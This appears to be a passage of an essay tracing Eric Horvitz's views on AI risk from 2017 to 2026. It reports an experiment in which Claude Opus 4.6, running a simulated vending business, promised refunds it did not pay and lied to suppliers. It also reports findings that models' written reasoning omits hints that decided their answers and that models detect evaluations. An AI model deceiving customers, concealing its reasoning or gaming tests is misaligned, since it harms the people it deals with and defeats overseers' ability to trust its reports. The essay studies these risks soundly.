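- Decisions by autonomous systems. In August 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a death in a 2019 crash that involved its Autopilot system, so courts have begun to answer the question of liability case by case.
- Explanation. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models hints that changed their answers and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time.
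- Surveillance. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after a facial recognition program wrongly matched his photograph to a shoplifter.
- Military use. The third AI100 panel concluded that military AI had gone from speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts", according to Smith.
- Inequality of wealth. The panel attributed more than 15% of the gains in the US stock market in 2025 to one maker of AI chips, Nvidia, as Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, noted, and such gains go to people who own shares.

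The editorial also omitted some concerns that the panel considered important. The panel warned that people can no longer assume photographs and recordings are genuine, that a few American and Chinese organizations control the most advanced AI, and that data centers are straining supplies of energy and fresh water. The first omission is the most surprising, because Horvitz had sat on the red team for propaganda and forged identities five months before the editorial.

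### Loss of control

In 2017 nobody could measure how much AI research AI systems could do, because they could do almost none. An intelligence explosion would require them to do most of it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, in October the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

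In an earlier report from September with the same main title, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still chose the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI added that its reasons for automating research did not make rapid self-improvement worth pursuing in itself, and that any decision to go ahead had to depend on whether people could keep control.

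Even if agents did 46% of all research work instantly, which is far more than OpenAI reported, people would still have to do the other 54%. Research would then go 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast, which is not an explosion. If the agents did 90%, it could go ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. Because most of the acceleration comes when people have almost nothing left to do, it matters most whether the agents' share keeps rising. For these tasks, it doubled in seven months.

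The complexity argument that Dietterich and Horvitz made in 2015 is consistent with the figures, since OpenAI's agents mostly do work that people could already do. But the argument is less reassuring now that machines have started to do the research themselves.

Loss of control also depends on whether AI systems are honest with the people who supervise them. In *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench*, published in February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs described giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a simulated vending machine business to run for a year and telling it to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. When a customer complained about an expired product, the model promised a refund but did not pay it. It noted in its reasoning, hidden from the customer, that every dollar counted. It also promised suppliers that it would buy only from them while it was buying from others.

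The money was imaginary, and the instruction encouraged ruthlessness. The case resembles the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem that Dietterich and Horvitz described in their 2015 article. The model did not resist correction, and Andon Labs could read its reasoning and could have stopped it at any time.

The experiment does show that a model can conceal misbehavior from the people it deals with when doing so serves its goal. That matters more as companies assign research to agents, because researchers will partly rely on the agents' reports. Testing may not settle how often models conceal misbehavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned in February 2026 that models were more commonly telling a test from real use. Bengio and his colleagues thought systems then were not yet capable enough to cause a serious loss of control, but were improving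 in the relevant abilities.

These developments show that Horvitz's division between imminent harms and what "some fear" has become much less useful, though they don't show that people have lost control of an AI system or that they will. Engineers now measure automated research and deception in models, as he had suggested they should.

### AI100 and the Partnership on AI

AI100, the first institution Horvitz called good news, has kept to its schedule. It published its second report in September 2021, from a panel led by Michael Littman, who had argued against doomsday fears in 2015. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which runs the project, summarized the report in *The latest chapter in a 100-year study* as a call to pay attention to the everyday uses of AI and the ways people were abusing it. The third, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge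 of Oxford chaired its panel of twelve.

A report every five years is a slow way to follow AI. ChatGPT appeared fourteen months after the second report, which left four years until the next one. Wooldridge's panel admitted, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it". When Wooldridge presented the report at Stanford, he discussed why the field's insiders had underestimated how far existing methods would go, according to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026). Selman had said something similar about the 2009 panel. Experts have now underestimated AI progress more than once, which is a reason to give less weight to their reassurances.

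AI100 also gave rise to the AI Index, which collects data on the field each year and comes closer to the "monitoring" Horvitz asked for. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counted a record 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. Some of the increase must come from wider use and more press coverage, so the count is weak evidence of whether AI has become more dangerous per user.

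In 2019 the Partnership on AI, which Horvitz co-chaired when he testified to the Senate, recommended ten minimum requirements for programs that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, and concluded that existing tools largely failed to meet them. In 2020 it launched a public database of AI incidents, which the AI Index has used for its counts. In 2023 it issued guidance on how to release large models safely, and guidelines on AI-generated media that OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC were among the first to support.

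It is harder to say whether any of this changed what companies did. The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, saying that it had learned from the discussions but had not found that the Partnership changed the attitudes of member companies.

There is a good case for study and voluntary practice. After Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the hospital program, they contacted its manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Together they tried a version that predicted health as well as cost, and it reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%. No law required the company to cooperate. Anthropic likewise chose to publish its reports on the misuse of Claude. Laws also take years to write, and a law drafted in 2017 would probably have been about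 classifiers and self-driving cars.

But the manufacturer had little to lose from correcting its program, and possibly something to gain. A political campaign that wants persuasive chatbots has no such reason to make them less persuasive, and criminals and foreign intelligence services do not join partnerships. Companies may also find it expensive to be more careful than their competitors. The European Union adopted a binding AI Act in 2024, so it evidently did not think voluntary measures were enough. But nobody has yet shown that the law reduces harm, and Wooldridge's panel found AI governance fragmented, with little international agreement.

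Study and voluntary practice have probably been enough to find problems, and sometimes to fix them when the fix cost little, but not where someone profits from the harm. Automated AI research may prove to be such a case. OpenAI's commitment to keep people in charge of whether to scale up or pause is voluntary, and those people work for a company that wants an automated researcher by 2028.

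## What Horvitz has said about AI risk since 2018

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president on AI and national defense. Horvitz was one of 15 commissioners. According to NSCAI, he was nominated by Adam Smith, then the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and its other members included Safra Catz of Oracle and Andrew Jassy of Amazon, according to NSCAI's *Final Report*. Several commissioners, including Horvitz, worked for companies that sell computing to the government they were advising.

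The commissioners delivered the final report in March 2021. They wanted the United States to be "AI-ready by 2025", according to Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report*, and they worried a great deal about China. At a hearing in September 2020, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), Schmidt said, "We want America to win." Horvitz was not among the four commissioners who testified that day.

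The recommendations on trustworthy AI grew out of NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a framework that the commission's group on ethics had produced in July of that year. The chapter summarized in NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* starts from the practical point that officials will not adopt AI systems that fail in unpredictable ways, and Congress will not pay for them. The commissioners asked for more research on security and on making systems interpretable, and for designs that limit the damage when one component fails. They thought the usual software testing methods were inadequate for AI, and wanted the Defense Department to test its systems continuously. They also wanted a full-time senior official for responsible AI in every agency critical to national security, and a way for people to appeal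 against what an AI system had done to them.

Much of this resembles what Horvitz had been recommending since 2015. The danger is also the one he had usually stressed, that machines will be unreliable rather than too intelligent.

The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. They judged that such weapons could be lawful if designers tested them properly and a human commander authorized their use, and they doubted that Russia or China would comply with a ban. They also wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only people may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. In 2017 Horvitz had worked on a scenario in which military competition removes slow human judgment from decisions about when to respond. The nuclear recommendation directly addresses that danger, but rushing to field AI by 2025 increases it.

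Fifteen people agreed on the final report, so it is not a reliable guide to Horvitz's own opinion on any one point. He does seem to stand by it, since he links to it, the ethics framework and the 2017 editorial on a page of his personal website, *AI, Responsibility, and Society*.

### GPT-4 and the call for a pause

In August 2022 Horvitz began studying an early version of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released the following March. (He gave that date in 2024, but in 2023 he had written "the fall of 2022".) He chaired Aether, Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee, which had early access to look for problems. Horvitz (2023) wrote in *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing* that the model "left me awestruck" and that the improvement over its predecessor felt like a phase transition, an abrupt change like water turning to ice.

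He thought experts outside computing should see it before the public did, and got permission to show it to them in confidence. Twenty of them wrote essays for a collection called the AI Anthology. Horvitz asked each to consider how such models might contribute to human flourishing, and how society could guide the models to bring the greatest benefit. This was nearly the opposite of the assignment at the February 2017 workshop, where he and his fellow organizers had set worst-case scenarios as homework. In his introductory essay, Horvitz raised worries about jobs, malicious uses, credit for artists, and how people will feel when they are no longer the best at intellectual work, but he did not mention extinction or loss of control.

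Other people were more alarmed. In March 2023 Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,100 others signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the development of more powerful AI (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). By late April the letter had more than 20,000 signatures, including a few from Microsoft engineers.

In *Microsoft's chief scientific officer, one of the world's leading A.I. experts*, Horvitz told Mathews (2023) that he respected the people who had signed the letter and that their anxiety was reasonable, but he called the request ill-defined and a distraction, and doubted that a pause was feasible. He preferred to "jump in, as opposed to pause", by which he meant investing more in understanding, guiding and "even regulating" the technology. He wanted regulators to deal with particular uses of AI, as agencies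 for housing, employment and road safety already did with older kinds of automation.

His complaint that the request was vague is fair, because someone has to decide which work stops. He said the Partnership on AI had spent time on that question. But his remark that six months "doesn't really mean very much" is an argument against a short pause, and someone who wanted a long one could agree with it. He also spoke of accelerating "research and development", which would help with safety only if understanding of the models improved faster than the models did. He admitted in the same interview that nobody yet understood everything happening inside the models.

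Mathews then asked Horvitz what concerned him most and least. Horvitz said he worried most about people using AI for disinformation, manipulation and impersonation. He was "least concerned with science-fiction-centric notions" of AI taking over and outsmarting humans in a way they could not escape.

### The 2023 extinction statement

One month later, on 30 May 2023, Horvitz's name appeared on a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Its signatories agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Horvitz among the AI scientists, with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed too. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction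 Statement Press Release* (2023), so it is very unlikely that someone added Horvitz's name without his knowledge.

On the same day, Horvitz announced the AI Anthology. He promised four new essays a week until the end of June and hoped they would lead to a future in which humanity flourishes.

Anyone who signs the statement accepts that AI could cause human extinction, that people can lower the risk, and that doing so deserves worldwide attention. This is much more than Horvitz had committed himself to in the 2017 editorial. But the statement includes no probability, date or remedy, and no account of how extinction would happen. In the press release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, went further and called for guardrails, new institutions and as much effort as the world had put into preventing nuclear war, but signatories endorsed only the statement.

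The signature is hard to reconcile with the April interview, but Horvitz may have thought an AI takeover very unlikely and still worth a great effort to prevent. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, about as many as countries officially attributed to Covid-19. Or he may have been thinking of people using AI to make a weapon, such as an engineered virus. That would require no takeover, and biosecurity became one of his main subjects in the following years. He could also have changed his mind in May, though nothing he published at the time suggests it.

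Microsoft did not adopt the statement as its own view. At the end of June its president, Brad Smith, argued that AI was no threat to humanity as long as people oversaw it, according to *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind* (Pitchers, 2023). Smith and Horvitz had founded the Aether committee together in 2016 and worked closely on the company's AI ethics, but they now differed in public, at least in their choice of words.

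### From 2024 to early 2026

Horvitz's clearest later statement on loss of control came in April 2024, when he and colleagues, all current or former leaders of AI100, proposed ten priorities for AI. The last was catastrophic outcomes. They wanted researchers to simulate and attack such scenarios in advance, including AI-designed pathogens that spread quickly and "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". They also called for laws to stop companies from deploying powerful systems that do not meet standards of due diligence. Horvitz had not mentioned regulation in the 2017 editorial.

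Two months later he finished an essay of his own, *A Moment in Time for AI* (Horvitz, 2024). Under "recognized risks" he named threats to biosecurity, to privacy and security, and to the integrity of news and other media, along with systems that are unfair, unsafe or unreliable. He did not list loss of control. He had probably not dropped the subject, because he cited the ten priorities in a footnote to the same passage, but he evidently did not consider it one of the first risks to name when writing alone. He also rejected laissez-faire, writing that outcomes "need not be dominated" by whatever happens when technology simply flows into society.

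The more original part of the essay is about how little scientists understand neural networks. Horvitz spent his early career on systems built from probability theory, whose designers could explain what every part meant. Neural networks work better, but much of their operation "remains a mystery", and scientists have to study them from the outside, much as they study nervous systems. In 2024 he presented this mainly as an exciting scientific problem, and he was still cheerful about it in January 2025, when he was interviewed for the Masters of Scale podcast episode *Flourishing in the age of AI*. His two main concerns in that interview were disinformation, which might leave his grandchildren in a "post epistemic world" where nobody can tell what is true, and the use of AI to design toxins. He called these "short to midterm concerns".

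In June 2025 The Guardian quoted Horvitz as saying that regulation "can speed us up done properly", since reliability and controls are part of progress in the field. The Trump administration had proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and Microsoft was reportedly lobbying for it. The article first ran under a headline in which Horvitz warned that the plan would "hold us back", so for a few days he seemed to have criticized the administration. In the fuller quotation, he was describing officials who say that regulation will hold the country back, and telling scientists to correct them. The newspaper changed the article, now titled *Regulation 'done properly' can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist*, and published a correction on 24 June. Horvitz defended regulation in general but took no position on whether states or the federal government should do it, whereas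 Microsoft told the newspaper that it wanted federal law to override state law on the safety of the most advanced models.

That October he described one of his biosecurity projects in a talk at MIT. His team had used AI to generate variants of a toxin, and a biotech company's screening system marked them as safe, according to The Tech's *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils* (2025). A government official suggested calling this "the first zero-day for AI and biosecurity", meaning a flaw that attackers can use before anyone has fixed it, and advised the team not to distribute its paper. The team held the paper back. This is better evidence of danger than anything Horvitz could offer in 2017 because a real defense failed, but getting past a screening system is still far from making a working weapon.

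He also worried in the talk that AI was weakening human agency. An assistant that suggests changes to a student's essay helps the student, he said, but one that writes the whole essay does not. He argued that current systems could not accurately infer what people want.

At Stanford on 24 February 2026, Horvitz said that AI would change the "trajectory of human existence", according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026). He expected AI's full effects on society to take decades, as those of steam and electricity had, and predicted that AI would help cure diseases such as Alzheimer's or make them manageable. One student was glad to hear something less alarmist than usual.

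When another student asked about safety assessments, Horvitz answered that the companies that produce AI models would at some point become "like electric power companies". The newspaper took him to mean that they cannot guarantee safety in everything their customers do. This is sensible for hospitals, where, as he pointed out, a medical model trained at one hospital often fails at another. It is a poor comparison for loss of control, because electricity has no behavior of its own, while a model's behavior depends heavily on how its maker trained it. A company that sells models also has an obvious interest in the idea that responsibility lies with its customers.

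### The 2026 editorial

On 4 June 2026 *Science* published "A narrowing window to understand AI", by Horvitz and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL. They argued that AI is developing faster than people's understanding of it. Without sustained effort, they wrote, people could end up relying on systems they can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*). They warned that people could permanently lose the chance to prevent this.

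Horvitz and West argued that even a partial understanding of a model, short of understanding every parameter, is useful if it lets people catch a risk before it is too deeply embedded to undo. They described three trends that are making models harder to understand, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*.

Horvitz and West wrote that AI systems now help to design and refine other AI systems, in "recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding". People can see the results but find it harder and harder to explain what produced them. Horvitz and West called this operational opacity, and proposed that any system that contributes to its own development should also produce explanations and supporting information for people to examine.

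AI agents also communicate with one another in growing networks, and their communication may drift from human language and ways of reasoning. The agents would still behave coherently, but an outside observer could not follow how they reached a decision. Horvitz and West recommended addressing this "interactional opacity" by studying groups of agents closely and encouraging the agents to communicate in ways that people can understand.

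The remaining trend concerns agents that stay with a person for a long time. Such an agent could learn the person's preferences and "latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty, and the need for social belonging". AI would then understand people increasingly well while people understood AI less. According to Pettersen's summary of the argument, AI optimized for engagement or approval may wear down people's curiosity and skepticism. Horvitz and West thought people might "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". Seven months earlier, Horvitz had told an MIT audience that AI could not infer preferences accurately. The two statements are compatible, because the earlier one was about current systems and the later one is about where they are heading, but the emphasis had changed a lot.

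Horvitz and West also noted that models are getting better at detecting evaluations and may give the answers that evaluators expect. They wanted developers to supplement the usual benchmarks with tests that look more like real use.

The trends Horvitz and West describe are plausible, but their remedies are less convincing. An explanation is useful only if it is true, and Chen, Benton and colleagues had already found in 2025 that a model's written reasoning often didn't mention a hint that had decided its answer. Agents that invent their own shorthand may be faster and cheaper than agents that write in English, so a company that insists on English could lose business to one that doesn't. An assistant that makes people feel understood will probably sell well. In TechRadar's account, Horvitz and West asked researchers and developers to act but did not explain what would make a reluctant company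 do so.

People can also understand a system without being able to stop it. In the data-center scenario from the 2017 workshop, the engineers soon realize what the runaway program is doing but still have to switch off the servers by hand.

### The 2017 and 2026 editorials compared

| | 2017 editorial | 2026 editorial |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the fear | "Some" people fear superintelligence and loss of control | Horvitz and West themselves |
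| How urgent it is | Nearer harms are "imminent"; superintelligence is a longer-term issue | The window is already narrowing |
| Mechanism | None given for loss of control | AI that builds AI, agents with their own ways of communicating, AI that models people |
| What they ask for | Studies, monitoring, conversations, and experts on verification, security and failsafe design | Explanations from AI systems, communication that people can follow, more realistic tests |

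The most striking change is that Horvitz reported other people's fear of superintelligence in 2017 and expressed a fear of his own in 2026, though not quite the same one. The 2026 argument has more in common with a nearer-term harm he listed in 2017, the difficulty of explaining a system's inferences. In 2017 that meant a doctor or judge who could not tell why a program had given a particular answer. By 2026 it had become a problem with how people build AI and live with it. The 2017 workshop had also devoted one of its six areas to a gradual loss of human agency, so he knew the idea of losing control slowly, by habit, before he wrote the first editorial.

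Horvitz and West's claim about the trend towards AI that designs AI is consistent with the doubts about runaway self-improvement that Horvitz and Thomas Dietterich published in 2015. Those doubts left room for significant jumps in ability, and the later claim can be true without any runaway process. Suppose AI systems make 1,000 design changes in each new generation of models, and people have time to study 600 of them. After ten generations, nobody has examined 4,000 of the changes, even though the pace never increased. Limits from complexity theory might prevent an intelligence explosion, but they would not help people keep up, since checking a large system is also a hard problem.

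The 2026 editorial is therefore compatible with continued doubt about an intelligence explosion. Horvitz wrote it with West, and the idea of recursive cycles may have come from either of them. It is about whether people can understand and guide AI, and Horvitz and West did not argue that AI will cause extinction. On the day it appeared, Horvitz also published "Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI", a post on Microsoft's blog about a more immediate danger.
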